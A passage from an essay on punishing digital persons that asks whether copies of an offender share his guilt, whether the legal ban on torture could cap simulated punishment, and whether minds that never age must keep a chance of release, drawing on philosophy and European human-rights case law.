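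## Are the copies of an offender guilty?

A limit of one instance would rule out the sentence in the murder case, but the community might object that it lets 99 murderers go free. That is true only if copies inherit the guilt of the person they came from. Suppose a digital person commits a murder in June, and compare four copies of him:

- The backup is a file he saved in May, which somebody starts up after the murder. It remembers nothing of the crime.
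- The working copy split off in July, when the murderer wanted someone to do a job elsewhere. It remembers the killing as its own act.
- The penal copy comes from the court, which made it after the trial only to have another instance to punish.
- The changed copy also split off in July, but it has since lived for 500 years, and its beliefs, wishes and temperament are all different now.

### Memory

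John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that people are accountable only for acts their consciousness reaches back to, which most readers take to mean acts they remember. If a court punishes someone for a life he can't remember, Locke asked, "what difference is there between that punishment, and being created miserable?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) traces the modern debate to this view. Locke's view convincingly implies that the backup is not guilty, since it would suffer for a murder it knew nothing about. The working copy and the penal copy would be guilty because they remember the murder, and the changed copy would be guilty only if it still remembered.

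But if guilt depends on memory, a murderer could become innocent by deleting the memory of the crime, and a court could make the backup guilty by giving it that memory. Modern followers of Locke rule out the second case by requiring that the act itself caused the memory in the right way. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, imagines a machine that gives an innocent woman, Barbara, perfect memories of a murder that Angela committed. He thinks Barbara still deserves no punishment, because her memories come from the machine and not from a murder.

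Copying creates another difficulty, because Locke meant his test to show who is the same person as whom. If the working copy and the penal copy are both the same person as the murderer, they must also be the same person as each other. Yet one could be in agony while the other felt no pain.

### Only the original

One simple answer is that only the instance that has been running since before the crime is guilty, because only that instance is the murderer. Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, describe identical twins, Barry and Larry. Barry robs a liquor store and kills the owner, then persuades the detectives that Larry did it. Larry is not to blame, however closely he resembles the killer, and on this view a copy is in Larry's position. The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case in which a man is about to die but a replica of him will live on. Parfit (1987) thought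 it fairly clear that the replica was somebody else, because their lives overlap.

This would make all four copies innocent. But computers normally move a file by copying it and erasing the old version, and Bostrom and Shulman think a digital mind can survive such a move. If it can't, a murderer could escape punishment by moving to another computer. If it can, the guilt of the working copy depends on whether anybody has erased the murderer, even though erasing him wouldn't change the copy's memories or character. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020) argues that any account of personal identity that rules out splitting is deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment.

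David Lewis reconciled splitting with identity by holding that if a person will later divide in two, two people were there all along, sharing one body. Muñoz Corcuera, in *On the relationship between moral responsibility and personal identity*, argues for theories of this kind partly because of how splitting affects the link between identity and responsibility. On Lewis's view, the working copy and the penal copy would both be guilty because both were present in June. The number of copies a court made after the trial would therefore determine how many people had committed the murder.

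### Connections that fade

Parfit argued, more radically, that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through memories, intentions, beliefs and character, rather than identity. Suppose surgeons transplant one half of a man's brain into each of his two brothers, and either half is enough to preserve his memories and character. He can't be both of the people who wake up, and nothing favours one over the other, so he seems to be neither. Yet this is nothing like dying, because psychological connections can run from one person to several.

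In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggested that a convict might deserve less punishment as his psychological connections to who he was at the time of the crime faded. Khoury and Matheson develop this idea with the story of Leon, a conquistador who massacres the people of an island at the age of 30, drinks from a well that prolongs life, and gradually changes. At 530 he has the character of a saint and no memory of the massacre. An unbroken chain of overlapping memories and traits still links him to the killer, much as one links an adult to the two-year-old she used to be, but none of the attitudes that led to the massacre remain. Khoury and Matheson conclude that he is no longer to blame, though he may owe compensation if he profited from the crime. A few good deeds would not have been enough, since only deep psychological change reduces blame.

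The changed copy would therefore deserve nothing. Randolph Clarke disagrees, and in *Still Guilty* he defends the view that a blameworthy person remains so forever, even after losing every attitude that lay behind the offence. Fazeli thinks that blame can end, but through the wrongdoer receiving the harm he deserves. Ordinary opinion gives Khoury and Matheson some support. Five studies in Mott's *Statutes of limitations and personal identity* found that people consider punishment less appropriate as time passes, partly because they think the offender's psychology has changed.

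For digital persons, this would make the timing of a trial very important. Someone running at a million times normal speed would live 500 years in about four and a half hours, so they could commit a murder in the morning and appear in court that afternoon thoroughly reformed. The victim's family would probably feel cheated, but if the change were real, the defendant would have lived through five centuries since the murder.

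A backup saved the night before the murder would share almost everything with the murderer, including the hatred that made him kill. On a theory that only counted connections, it would be nearly as guilty as he is. To avoid this, only connections that run forward from the crime can count. In Pummer's example, a man about to divide intends one of his successors to rob a bank and the other to give money to charity. The charitable successor may deserve something for having formed the plan, or for failing to warn the bank, but no more if the robbery happens than if it doesn't. A backup that already contained the plan to murder could likewise be guilty of planning the murder but not of committing it.

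### Owning an act

The American philosopher David Shoemaker argued in 2012 that someone can be responsible for an act without being the person who did it. The usual objection is that nobody can deserve punishment for what somebody else did. But suppose a surgeon transplants a criminal's cerebrum into another body, and the patient wakes up remembering the crime and looking forward to getting away with it. If people are living organisms, as some philosophers think, the patient is not the criminal, yet it is hard to believe that he deserves no blame.

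Responsibility may depend instead on whether the act is the patient's own, meaning that he embraces it and it fits his central beliefs, desires and character. Several people can own the same act in this sense. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* makes a similar case, and the 2015 paper describes several ways we can be responsible for actions we did not perform. Gurba (2023) resists separating responsibility from identity, and argues in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that any view of our identity over time has ethical implications.

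Ownership and overall connection usually go together, but they could come apart in the changed copy. If it had forgotten its early life and taken up a new religion, but still hated the victim and was glad of his death, it might own the murder despite having little else in common with the murderer. The four theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | Backup | Working copy | Penal copy | Changed copy |
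|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Innocent | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty if it remembers |
| Only the original | Innocent | Innocent | Innocent | Innocent |
| Connections from the crime | Innocent of murder | Guilty | Guilty | Innocent |
| Ownership of the act | Innocent of murder | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty if it still embraces the act |

None of the theories distinguishes the penal copy from the working copy, because under each of them a copy's guilt depends on how it is related to the crime, not on why someone made it.

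### The division problem

If the working copy is guilty, we still need to know how much punishment it deserves. Pummer imagines a repentant killer whose brain halves end up in two new bodies after a road accident. He calls the resulting people Lefty and Righty, and argues roughly as follows:

1. If only Lefty had survived, he would deserve the killer's full sentence.
2. What Lefty deserves can't depend on the mere existence of another person.
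3. So Lefty deserves the full sentence even though Righty survived too.
4. By the same reasoning, so does Righty.
5. The accident has therefore doubled the total punishment deserved.

Ten rounds of division would produce 1,024 people and 1,024 full sentences, all for one murder. Many people would find this hard to accept, because nobody has done anything worse than before. The obvious alternative is to share one sentence among all the instances. With a sentence of 20 years, the two rules give these results:

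| Instances | Total if each deserves the full sentence | Each instance's share of one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 40 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 2,000 years | 73 days |
| 1,024 | 20,480 years | 7 days |
| 7,305 | 146,100 years | 1 day |

If copies share a punishment, a murderer can reduce his own to a day by making enough of them. A court could refuse to shorten the sentence of anyone who copied himself for that purpose, but Pummer's deeper objection is that Lefty would deserve less through luck, because Righty happened to survive. Luck can affect how much punishment someone suffers, but not how much he deserves. Satan, for example, would not deserve less if he found a bunker where no punishment could reach him. Pummer allows that debts may be different, since a creditor can forgive a debt on a whim, so a hundred copies of a borrower might each owe a hundredth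 of the loan.

Giving every copy the full sentence creates a problem if minds can also merge. Suppose Angela deserves 20 years for a planned murder and Barbara 15 for an impulsive one, and the two merge into one person, Carol. If we average their sentences, Carol deserves 17.5 years. Now suppose Angela first divides into a million people, who all merge with Barbara a few seconds later to form Dorothy. If each of the million deserves 20 years, the average is almost exactly 20. Dorothy would get about two and a half years more than Carol because of a few seconds of copying. Giving extra weight to the less guilty would change the figures but not remove the difference. Pummer takes this as some reason to rethink whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer at all.

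A reply, *There's No Need to Rethink Desert*, points out that people always deserve punishment for a particular act. Angela's million successors each deserve 20 years, but all for the same murder, so Dorothy, like Carol, deserves punishment for only two murders. This solves the puzzle about merging, but it doesn't stop the total punishment deserved from growing while the copies remain separate.

A court could, however, reduce the total punishment by merging the copies. Pummer argues that punishing a merged person satisfies desert as fully as punishing each of the people who merged. If he is right, a retributivist who thinks that 100 nearly identical instances each deserve 20 years could merge them and impose 20 years once. By her own standards, nobody would escape punishment, but the total would fall from 2,000 years to 20.

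### Making someone in order to punish them

Even if the penal copy is guilty, the court may wrong it by making it. A reason to punish the guilty is not a reason to create more guilty people, just as a duty to keep promises is not a reason to make more promises. A retributivist should find a world with two unpunished murderers worse than a world with one, so a court that copies a murderer creates the problem it then claims to solve.

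Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Either answer is a problem for the court, which has either created a new person to suffer or imposed the sentence twice on one offender for one crime. The fact that the copy would not otherwise exist would carry some weight against its complaint if its life were worth living, but its separate life contains nothing except punishment. Bostrom and Shulman say we should try to avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if they would approve of their own creation, because a designer could engineer that approval.

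"White Christmas" (2014), an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, shows how easily a copy made for another purpose can end up being punished. The police make a copy of a murder suspect to get evidence and trick it into confessing. An officer then sets it to live through a thousand years a minute, or 1.44 million years a day, and leaves it running over Christmas. The copy remembers the crime, so most of the theories would count it as guilty, but no court has sentenced it, and the police have no reason to keep it conscious after the confession.

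### The 99 copies

If the 99 copies in the murder case come from a backup made before the crime, the court is torturing 99 people who are innocent of the murder under all four theories. If the court copied the murderer after the crime, the copies would be guilty under most of the theories, but the court should not have made them. The court's case is strongest if the murderer had already copied himself, so that 100 people who remember the killing were living separate lives when the police arrived.

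The court would then have to be very sure that guilt passes to copies. Pummer cites the English jurist William Blackstone's rule that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as an exact ratio, the rule forbids punishing anybody whose chance of innocence is greater than one in eleven, or about 9%. Philosophers disagree so much about identity that it would be hard to put the chance that only the original is guilty below 9%. The same doubt applies to every copy, so if the court is wrong about one, it is wrong about all 99.

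The length of the sentence raises a problem even for punishing the original offender. Leon became a different sort of person over 500 years of ordinary life, and a thousand years of pain would presumably change a prisoner at least as much. If Khoury and Matheson are right, the person suffering in the later centuries might have so little in common with the murderer that he no longer deserved to suffer.

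## Could the ban on torture serve as a universal cap?

Most of the objections so far depend on a view about desert or personal identity that a community could reject. International law forbids states to torture anyone, whatever that person has done, and this rule avoids those disputes. A framework keeper that adopted it as its cap would not need to know what a murder deserves or which copies of the murderer are guilty.

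### A rule without exceptions

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture*, adopted in 1984, defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, for a purpose such as getting information, intimidating or punishing. The definition also requires that a public official inflict the pain, instigate it or acquiesce in it. Under Article 2, neither war nor any other emergency can justify torture. Article 16 requires states to prevent other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment, but Article 2 rules out exceptions only for torture. Karapetyan (2016), in *A Recurring Phenomenon*, notes that various states have admitted that their conduct may be cruel or degrading while denying that it is torture.

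Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights leaves no such gap, because it bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment in equally absolute terms. The European Court of Human Rights applied it in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). Magnus Gäfgen had kidnapped and killed a boy in Frankfurt, but after arresting him the police thought the boy might still be alive. An officer told Gäfgen that a specially trained colleague was on his way to cause him intolerable pain without leaving a trace. After about ten minutes of interrogation under this threat, Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body. The Court accepted that the police were trying to save a child's life, but held that they had still broken Article 3, because neither the conduct of the person mistreated nor the officers' motive can excuse a breach.

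The Court classified the threat as inhuman treatment, not torture. It has called treatment inhuman when, for example, officials planned it, kept it up for hours and caused injury or intense suffering. Treatment is degrading if it makes victims feel fear and inferiority that can humiliate them. "Torture" is a term of special stigma for deliberate inhuman treatment that causes very serious and cruel suffering. Article 3 forbids all of these, so a keeper that copied it would not have to decide exactly where torture begins, the question Roache and her critics could not settle.

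The Court also called the right inalienable, meaning that its holder can't give it away. If the keeper took the same view, a community couldn't defend a simulated hell by showing that its members had agreed to the penalty when they joined.

### Whose law makes a sanction lawful?

The UN definition of torture, in Article 1, excludes pain "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions". This is its main weakness as a cap on punishment, because a cap would have to limit lawful sanctions too. Some exclusion of this kind makes sense, since even a decent prison makes people suffer on purpose. But the article doesn't specify whose law decides whether a sanction is lawful.

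On the wide reading, national law determines whether a punishment counts as torture. Médecins Sans Frontières' *Torture, inhuman and degrading treatment* takes this view of peacetime, concluding that the definition doesn't cover corporal punishments that a domestic penal code authorises if a regular court imposes them after a fair trial. If this is right, the court in the murder case isn't torturing anyone, because its code prescribes the pain. A community could then legalise any simulated hell by passing a statute.

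The drafting history gives this reading some support. The UN's 1975 declaration against torture, the model for the Convention, had tied the exclusion to the UN's minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners. According to Karapetyan, negotiators dropped the reference after some states objected that it would give a non-binding document something like legal force. The International Association of Penal Law had suggested excluding only sanctions that were not themselves cruel, inhuman or degrading, and Denmark a general reference to international rules on detention. The working group adopted neither proposal. The legal scholar Chris Ingelse thinks the final wording helped to persuade states that used corporal punishment under Islamic law to ratify.

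Nigel Rodley, the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture in the 1990s, defended the narrow reading after Saudi Arabia challenged his concern with corporal punishment. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, Rodley (1997) argued that "lawful sanctions" must mean practices the international community widely accepts as legitimate, such as imprisonment. Otherwise, any punishment a state enacted would be lawful, however cruel. He pointed out that the definition of torture lists punishment as one of its purposes. He added that cruel punishments are unlawful by definition, so they can't be lawful sanctions.

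That last argument assumes that "lawful" refers to international law, which the other side denies. The argument from the list of purposes is better, though a defender of the wide reading could say that "punishment" there means beatings by guards without a court's authority. Rodley's strongest point is that the wide reading would let each state decide what the treaty forbids.

His test would be less secure in a future of many communities, because it depends on what most of them accept. If most came to punish people with simulated pain, that punishment might pass his test. The Asia Pacific Forum also holds that the clause can't justify corporal punishment, but it judges lawfulness partly by the UN's written standards for prisoners, which wouldn't change just because practice did.

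UN bodies now generally condemn corporal punishment. In *Osbourne v. Jamaica* (2000), the Human Rights Committee found that sentencing a robber to ten strokes with a tamarind switch broke the ban on cruel punishment, whether or not anyone carried out the sentence. The Committee against Torture was slower to condemn the practice. In 1990, the Netherlands asked the committee's members to explain the lawful-sanctions clause and got no reply. In 2002, the committee told Saudi Arabia that flogging and amputation were incompatible with the Convention, and it repeated the criticism more than a decade later.

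Some states still disagree. Karapetyan lists Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Yemen among those that treated corporal punishment as a normal penalty, including flogging for adultery and amputation for theft. Several former British colonies also kept it. Most states that base such penalties on Islamic law had joined the Convention without entering a reservation. But the dissent is narrower than this list suggests, since Rodley observed that the overwhelming majority of states in the Organization of the Islamic Conference had no corporal punishment in their laws.

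A keeper could avoid the dispute by leaving the clause out of its cap. It could also adopt the Penal Law Association's wording, which would still allow ordinary imprisonment.

### The birching of Anthony Tyrer

The leading European case concerns a fairly mild beating. In 1972, a court on the Isle of Man, a self-governing British island, sentenced a fifteen-year-old boy to three strokes of the birch. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978) describes how two policemen held him over a table, with his trousers and underpants down, while a third beat him. After the third stroke, his father attacked one of the officers. The birch raised the boy's skin without cutting it, and he was sore for about a week and a half.

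The Court found the birching degrading, though neither torture nor inhuman. It recognised that nearly every punishment humiliates people to some extent. The Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *Corporal Punishment* quotes the Court's remark that it would be "absurd" to call punishment in general degrading for that reason. Birching was worse because it was institutionalised violence, in which officials treated the boy as an object in their power. The birch might well deter crime, but the Court thought it was still degrading.

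The ruling changed practice before it changed the law. According to Hansard (1981), the record of British parliamentary debates, the island's senior judge told its courts that birching now breached the Convention, but the penalty was still on the statute book three years later. Hilliard and Duranti (2023), in *Human Rights at the Edges of Late Imperial Britain*, follow the wider dispute to Montserrat, in the Caribbean, and as late as 1990. A framework keeper might similarly have to tolerate a community that keeps a forbidden penalty in its code as a statement of principle but never uses it. A simulated hell that is never used hurts nobody, though *Osbourne* suggests that the keeper should object as soon as a court imposes it on someone.

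### Does guilt weaken the case against torture?

A community that rejects human-rights law will ask why the ban should protect a murderer. Philosophers have given several explanations of why torture is wrong, mostly with interrogation in mind, and some apply to punishment better than others.

The American philosopher Henry Shue, in a 1978 article, emphasised that torture is an assault on the defenceless. A soldier may kill an enemy who can fight back, but may not attack one who has surrendered. A convicted murderer in a cell is as defenceless as an innocent person. In one respect he is worse off than someone under interrogation, who might be able to stop the pain by talking, because he can do nothing to shorten his thousand years. The community could reply that he could have avoided the pain by not killing. A more serious difficulty is that prisons also confine people who can't resist, so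 defencelessness can't fully explain why torture is wrong.

David Sussman, another American philosopher, argued in 2005 that torture turns a person's own agency against him. The pain and the longing for relief are the victim's own, yet they press him to give in to the torturer, so he feels like an accomplice in his own defeat. This is true even if he is guilty of a crime. The account fits interrogation best, because an interrogator wants the victim to betray something. It would also fit the apostasy case closely if the community offered to release anyone who returned to the faith, since the apostate's pain would then push him to give up his own convictions. If the hell offered no release, it is less clear what the prisoner would be complicit in.

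Jeremy Waldron has called the ban on torture a legal archetype, meaning a rule that expresses the spirit of a whole body of law. Here that spirit is a commitment not to rule people through brutality. If lawyers found a way around the ban, rules against lesser abuses, such as beating or humiliating prisoners, would look arbitrary. This argument applies fully to the guilty, since the law uses most of its force on convicted offenders. Its weakness as a basis for a universal cap is that a community might say its own law has a different spirit.

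### Reiman on deserved torture

These explanations won't satisfy a retributivist who thinks that a torturer deserves torture. The American philosopher Jeffrey Reiman accepts that claim but opposes torturing the torturer. In *Justice, Civilization, and the Death Penalty* (1985), he starts from the equality of persons. He argues that a crime places the criminal above the victim, and that doing the same thing back to the criminal restores their equality. He adds that a rational agent implicitly authorises others to treat him as he treats them. Reiman concludes that the offender deserves to suffer as much as he made his victim suffer, and that the victim has a right to impose that suffering.

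But victims don't have to use their right to punish. They may forgive, and a state that takes over their right may punish less than it is entitled to. Reiman describes a range of just punishments. The upper limit is what the offender did, and anything more wrongs him. Anything below the lower limit makes the crime look trivial, which wrongs the victim. If justice always required the upper limit, a society would have to choose between being barbaric and being unjust. A small fine for rape would be too little, but a long prison term is just even if it hurts less than the rape did.

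Within that range, Reiman thinks a civilised state should refuse to do the most horrible things even to people who deserve them. Torture combines intense pain with one person's complete subjection to another, and anyone who continues it must be able to ignore the victim's obvious physical need for relief. He regards growing reluctance to cause pain as part of civilisation. A society that publicly refuses to torture the guilty shows this reluctance and strengthens it in others.

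One of Reiman's examples would be easier to carry out on a digital person. Strict retaliation might require a court to nearly kill a multiple murderer and revive him, once for each victim but the last, and then execute him. Reiman calls this monstrous. If a digital person murdered ten people, a court with a backup of him could execute him ten times, restoring him after each of the first nine. Under Reiman's argument, a community could refuse to do this without denying his guilt, even if it thought he deserved it.

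This is probably the best argument to offer a harsh community, because the community could accept it without changing its view of what offenders deserve. But Reiman admits that people dispute the direction and worth of civilisation, and a fanatical community might see its tolerance of pain as a strength and mercy as decadence. His lower limit also depends partly on the human lifespan. He thinks that thirty years in prison can't trivialise a murder because they take most of a person's adult life, and a digital person who never aged would lose a far smaller share. Reiman's theory might therefore require much longer sentences for digital persons, though it would not require painful ones.

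### Emergencies and deterrence

Critics of the absolute ban include the legal scholar Steven Greer, who described the Court's interpretation in *Gäfgen* as "legal fetishism" that can lead to injustice (quoted in Strasbourg Observers, 2020). One could argue in support that an absolute rule protecting the kidnapper seems to ignore the child's rights.

Threshold deontologists object more generally that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but only up to a point. On this view, torturing one person is permissible if refusing would let a city burn. The retributivist Michael Moore holds a view of this kind. Reiman also denies that his argument supports an absolute ban, since a horrible act may be justified if it prevents something even worse. Opponents answer that any threshold is arbitrary and that officials will persuade themselves they have reached it.

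These objections do little to justify penal torture. The police in Frankfurt believed they might still save the boy's life, but a court that punishes a murderer cannot save his victim. A similar emergency could arise only from the need to deter other murders, and the community would have to show that pain deters murderers whom a long prison sentence would not. Such evidence is hard to get. Reiman discusses a study by the economist Isaac Ehrlich, which estimated that each execution saved seven or eight lives, and notes that the effect disappeared when other researchers left out the years 1963 to 1969. The philosopher Ernest van den Haag thought common sense could replace such evidence, since people are most deterred by what they fear most. But a legislature that followed this reasoning consistently could never stop increasing the pain.

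A threshold might still matter to the keeper, because a community could threaten to torture a thousand prisoners unless the keeper let it torture one. A keeper that decided by the number of victims would give in, and other communities would learn to make the same threat. The keeper therefore has a practical reason to follow an absolute rule even if threshold deontology is true.

A better objection to calling the ban absolute is that judges could bring some balancing back in through the definition of prohibited treatment. The European Court accepts no excuse once treatment is severe enough, but it decides whether treatment is severe enough by looking at all the circumstances, including the purpose of the treatment and whether it happened in an atmosphere of heightened emotion. A universal cap would need a more precise definition, perhaps with a list of forbidden treatments alongside the general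 wording.

### Pain without a body

Existing law covers mental suffering, so a digital person's lack of a body is not a serious obstacle. REDRESS's *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)* reports that the Court agreed with the charity that a threat of torture can be ill-treatment even without physical injury. Strasbourg Observers describes the suggestion that the victim's powerlessness and the authorities' control may matter at least as much as physical harm. A jailer who can pause, copy or edit a prisoner has more control than any human torturer has had. But some of the law's wording would need to change, because the Court speaks of the right of "every human being", which might exclude digital persons who were never human.

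Ill-treatment of a digital prisoner would be harder to prove. Gäfgen also claimed that the police had assaulted him, but the doctors who recorded his bruises hadn't established what caused them, and the Court rejected the claim as unproven. A digital prisoner has no bruises, and a jailer could delete the prisoner's memory of the pain. When a human detainee enters custody healthy and comes out injured, the Court requires the state to explain how it happened. Similarly, a keeper could require jailers to store a complete record of each prisoner's mental states, and presume ill-treatment if any of it was missing.

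Duration is one of the factors that make treatment inhuman, and for fast minds it would have to be measured in subjective time. The ten minutes in *Gäfgen* would last 19 years for a prisoner running a million times faster than normal. If a jailer instead altered a prisoner's sense of time so that a year felt like ten, the legal question would be how severe the extra distress was. Ordinary boredom might not qualify as inhuman treatment, however long it seemed to last.

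Isolation would need the most attention. The Nelson Mandela Rules, the UN's 2015 standards for prisoners, forbid more than 15 consecutive days of solitary confinement, which they define as at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact. For a prisoner running a million times faster than a human, 15 subjective days pass in 1.3 seconds. A visitor running at human speed who paused for one second before answering would keep the prisoner waiting for more than eleven days. Luke Davies was right to worry that a speeded-up prisoner would be shut in with his thoughts. A jailer could avoid this by giving him companions who ran at the same speed. Without them, a long sentence at high speed would be extreme solitary confinement, even if the jailer intended no pain.

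### The sentences it would catch and miss

Applied to digital persons, the rules give roughly these results. The second column assumes that the community's own code authorises the punishment:

| Sentence | Torture on the narrow reading? | Torture on the wide reading? | Forbidden by Article 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder case: 1,000 years of pain for each instance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Apostasy case: hell without end | Yes | No | Yes |
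| Three simulated strokes of the birch | Probably not | No | Yes, as degrading |
| 1,000 years alone at high speed | Probably | No | Yes |
| 10,000 years in a decent prison with company | No | No | Probably not |

In the murder case, the ban protects all 100 instances, including any that are guilty. It also protects the apostates, without requiring the keeper to decide whether leaving a religion can be a crime. A religious court could not escape the ban by saying it was not part of any government. Rodley held states responsible for the sentences of village and religious courts if they authorised or acquiesced in them. By the same reasoning, a keeper that knew about the hell and allowed it to run would share responsibility for it.

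The last row is the main difficulty. Imprisonment is the standard example of a lawful sanction, and the ban on torture sets no limit on its length, though Article 3 also bears on whole-life sentences. Anthony Tyrer would surely have preferred another three strokes to ten thousand years in even the most comfortable prison. Reiman's reason for treating physical pain differently is that severe pain takes over the whole mind, whereas a prisoner can sometimes forget his loss of liberty by thinking about something else. That may explain why a short beating can be wrong when a short prison term is not, but it doesn't make ten thousand years in prison a mild punishment. A community could therefore punish severely without breaking the ban, by imposing sentences of any length in sufficiently pleasant prisons.

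## Must a person who never ages have a chance of release?

Under European law, a state may imprison someone for life, but the sentence must leave some chance of release, even if the prison is pleasant. Judges developed this rule for people who grow old and die, so it is unclear how much of it makes sense for a person who does neither.

### The right to hope

The rule comes from a German murder case. Prosecutors accused a Berlin police officer, who also sold drugs, of shooting an addict in 1973 to stop him going to the police. The law required a life sentence for such a murder, and the trial court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether that sentence was compatible with human dignity. According to the court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 21 June 1977* (1977), the expert witnesses disagreed about what life imprisonment does to people. One had examined more than 100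 life prisoners after about 20 years inside and found that imprisonment did not typically harm their personalities. A prison director who knew 78 life prisoners described them as hopeless and helpless, and thought that nobody could atone for a crime for more than ten years.

The judges upheld the life sentence, on condition that the prisoner keeps a real chance of regaining liberty. A possible pardon was not enough, because officials granted pardons at their own discretion and no court could review a refusal. Parliament had to specify in a statute when and how a life prisoner could get out. The resulting provision has been in force since 1982, and the Federal Constitutional Court later traced it to this judgment. In 1986 the court considered the case of an 86-year-old man who had sent fifty people to the gas chambers, and held that a state can't reserve release for prisoners who are infirm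 or close to death. A digital person might never be either, so a law that released only such prisoners might never release them.

In *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), sixteen of seventeen judges at the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to Article 3's ban on inhuman or degrading punishment. The case concerned three men serving whole-life orders, which exclude parole. Under the published policy, a minister would free such prisoners only if they were terminally ill or physically incapacitated. The Court doubted that being freed only to die at home or in a hospice counted as release.

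The Court mainly argued that a state needs a legitimate penal reason to hold someone, such as punishment, deterrence, public protection or rehabilitation. The balance among these reasons can change over the years, and only a review can show whether any of them still justifies detention. Without a review, nothing a prisoner does can shorten his punishment, which increases with time: "the longer the prisoner lives, the longer his sentence".

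A life sentence must therefore be reducible both in law and in practice. Somebody must be able to review it and find that the prisoner has changed so much that no penal reason for detention remains. The prisoner is entitled to know from the first day what he must do, and when, to be considered for release. None of this guarantees release, and the three applicants accepted that the state might keep holding them because they were dangerous.

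Judge Ann Power-Forde, who voted with the majority, called this "the right to hope". She thought people who commit even the most abhorrent acts keep their humanity and with it the capacity to change, so denying them all hope would be degrading. Her reasoning doesn't depend on the offender having a body or a limited lifespan. A digital person who can be held responsible can presumably also come to regret what he did.

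The Court left the date of the review to each state but found clear support for holding one within 25 years. The Rome Statute set up the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and other grave crimes. It requires that court's judges to review a life sentence after 25 years and at least every three years after that. They consider, among other things, whether the prisoner has genuinely dissociated himself from the crime and could resettle in society. Of the 32 European states that had a fixed review date in 2013, 21 held the first review before the twenty-fifth year, including Sweden, which held it after ten.

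### Chances that exist only on paper

*Murray v. the Netherlands* (2016) concerned a man who had killed a six-year-old girl on the Caribbean island of Curaçao. He could ask for a pardon, but the authorities had never given him the psychiatric treatment he needed to have any chance of getting one. The Court therefore held that his sentence was irreducible in practice.

A jailer could do something similar to a digital prisoner much more thoroughly. If the jailer restored him every night to his state that morning, the prisoner could never reform and would be as dangerous at every review as before. By the reasoning in *Murray*, his sentence would be irreducible even if the statute provided for a review every week.

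The Court was less demanding in *Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom* (2017). British ministers had left their restrictive policy in place after *Vinter*, but an English court had since ruled that the power to release prisoners on "compassionate grounds" must be read in line with Article 3. Most of the Strasbourg judges accepted this. Judge Sajó (2017), in *Case of Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom*, objected that "compassionate grounds" could not give prisoners the specific guidance required by *Murray*. The European Court of Human Rights recorded that, at the time of the hearing, 56 people were serving whole-life sentences and none had been released since *Vinter*. Only a few years had passed, so this is weak evidence that they had no real chance of release. But Pettigrew, in *A Vinter Retreat*, reads the 2013 *Vinter* judgment as promising a prospect of release as well as a review, and a power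 that nobody has yet used offers little prospect of release.

Turkey has not complied at all. In 2014 the Court ruled against the "aggravated" life sentence of Abdullah Öcalan, founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), because it ruled out conditional release. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises the Court's judgments, handles his case with similar ones as the Gurban group. In KurdPress' *Öcalan's Lawyers*, his legal team says that Turkey missed a June 2026 deadline for reporting progress and that a new law on postponing sentences leaves him out. In December 2026 the committee expressed deep concern that nothing had changed and asked for information by the end of 2027, according to *Türkiye’ye ‘Umut Hakkı’ için ek süre*, an article in the pro-Kurdish newspaper Yeni Özgür Politika that prints the committee's decision.

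The Court still holds this position. In August 2026 the European Court of Human Rights (2026) held by 15 votes to 2 that the aggravated life sentence of Osman Kavala, a Turkish businessman and human-rights defender, also violated Article 3. It ruled that his prosecution was meant to silence him and that Turkey must release him as soon as possible. He was still in prison when the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers discussed the case in September (*Kavala v. Türkiye*, 2026). The Court depends on governments to carry out its judgments, but a framework keeper with access to the computers could release digital prisoners itself.

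### Can a crime forfeit hope?

Tens of thousands of people in the United States are serving life without parole. They may still receive a pardon or commutation, which came up in a Californian case before the Federal Constitutional Court (2005), but nobody has to review whether their detention still serves a purpose. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld the sentence for a man caught with 672 grams of cocaine, but in *Graham v. Florida* (2010) it barred the sentence for juveniles who have not killed anyone.

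Defenders of the sentence for murder can argue that some criminals forfeit hope. Someone who kills a child has taken away everything the child could hope for, and can hardly complain about losing his own prospects. England's Court of Appeal took a related view in 2014, when it held that just punishment for the most heinous crimes may require a whole-life order. A retributivist could add that the reviewers ask the wrong question, because the murder doesn't become any less bad while the murderer is in prison. If he deserved life on the first day, he still deserves it after 25 years.

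This assumes that deep psychological change doesn't reduce blame, which philosophers dispute. Even if that is true, the argument depends on a life sentence being a limited amount of punishment. A judge who gives life to a 30-year-old human knows that it will probably last about fifty years, and may think that the crime deserves fifty years. A life sentence has no particular length for someone who never ages, so a judge who intends fifty years would have to specify that term. Otherwise, the punishment will eventually exceed anything the crime could deserve, unless the crime deserves endless punishment.

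The forfeiture argument would also apply to torture. If a murderer loses the right to hope because he destroyed someone else's hopes, a torturer should lose the right not to be tortured. Few supporters of life without parole would accept that, and the rest need a separate reason why the right to hope is easier to lose.

### Reviews in subjective time

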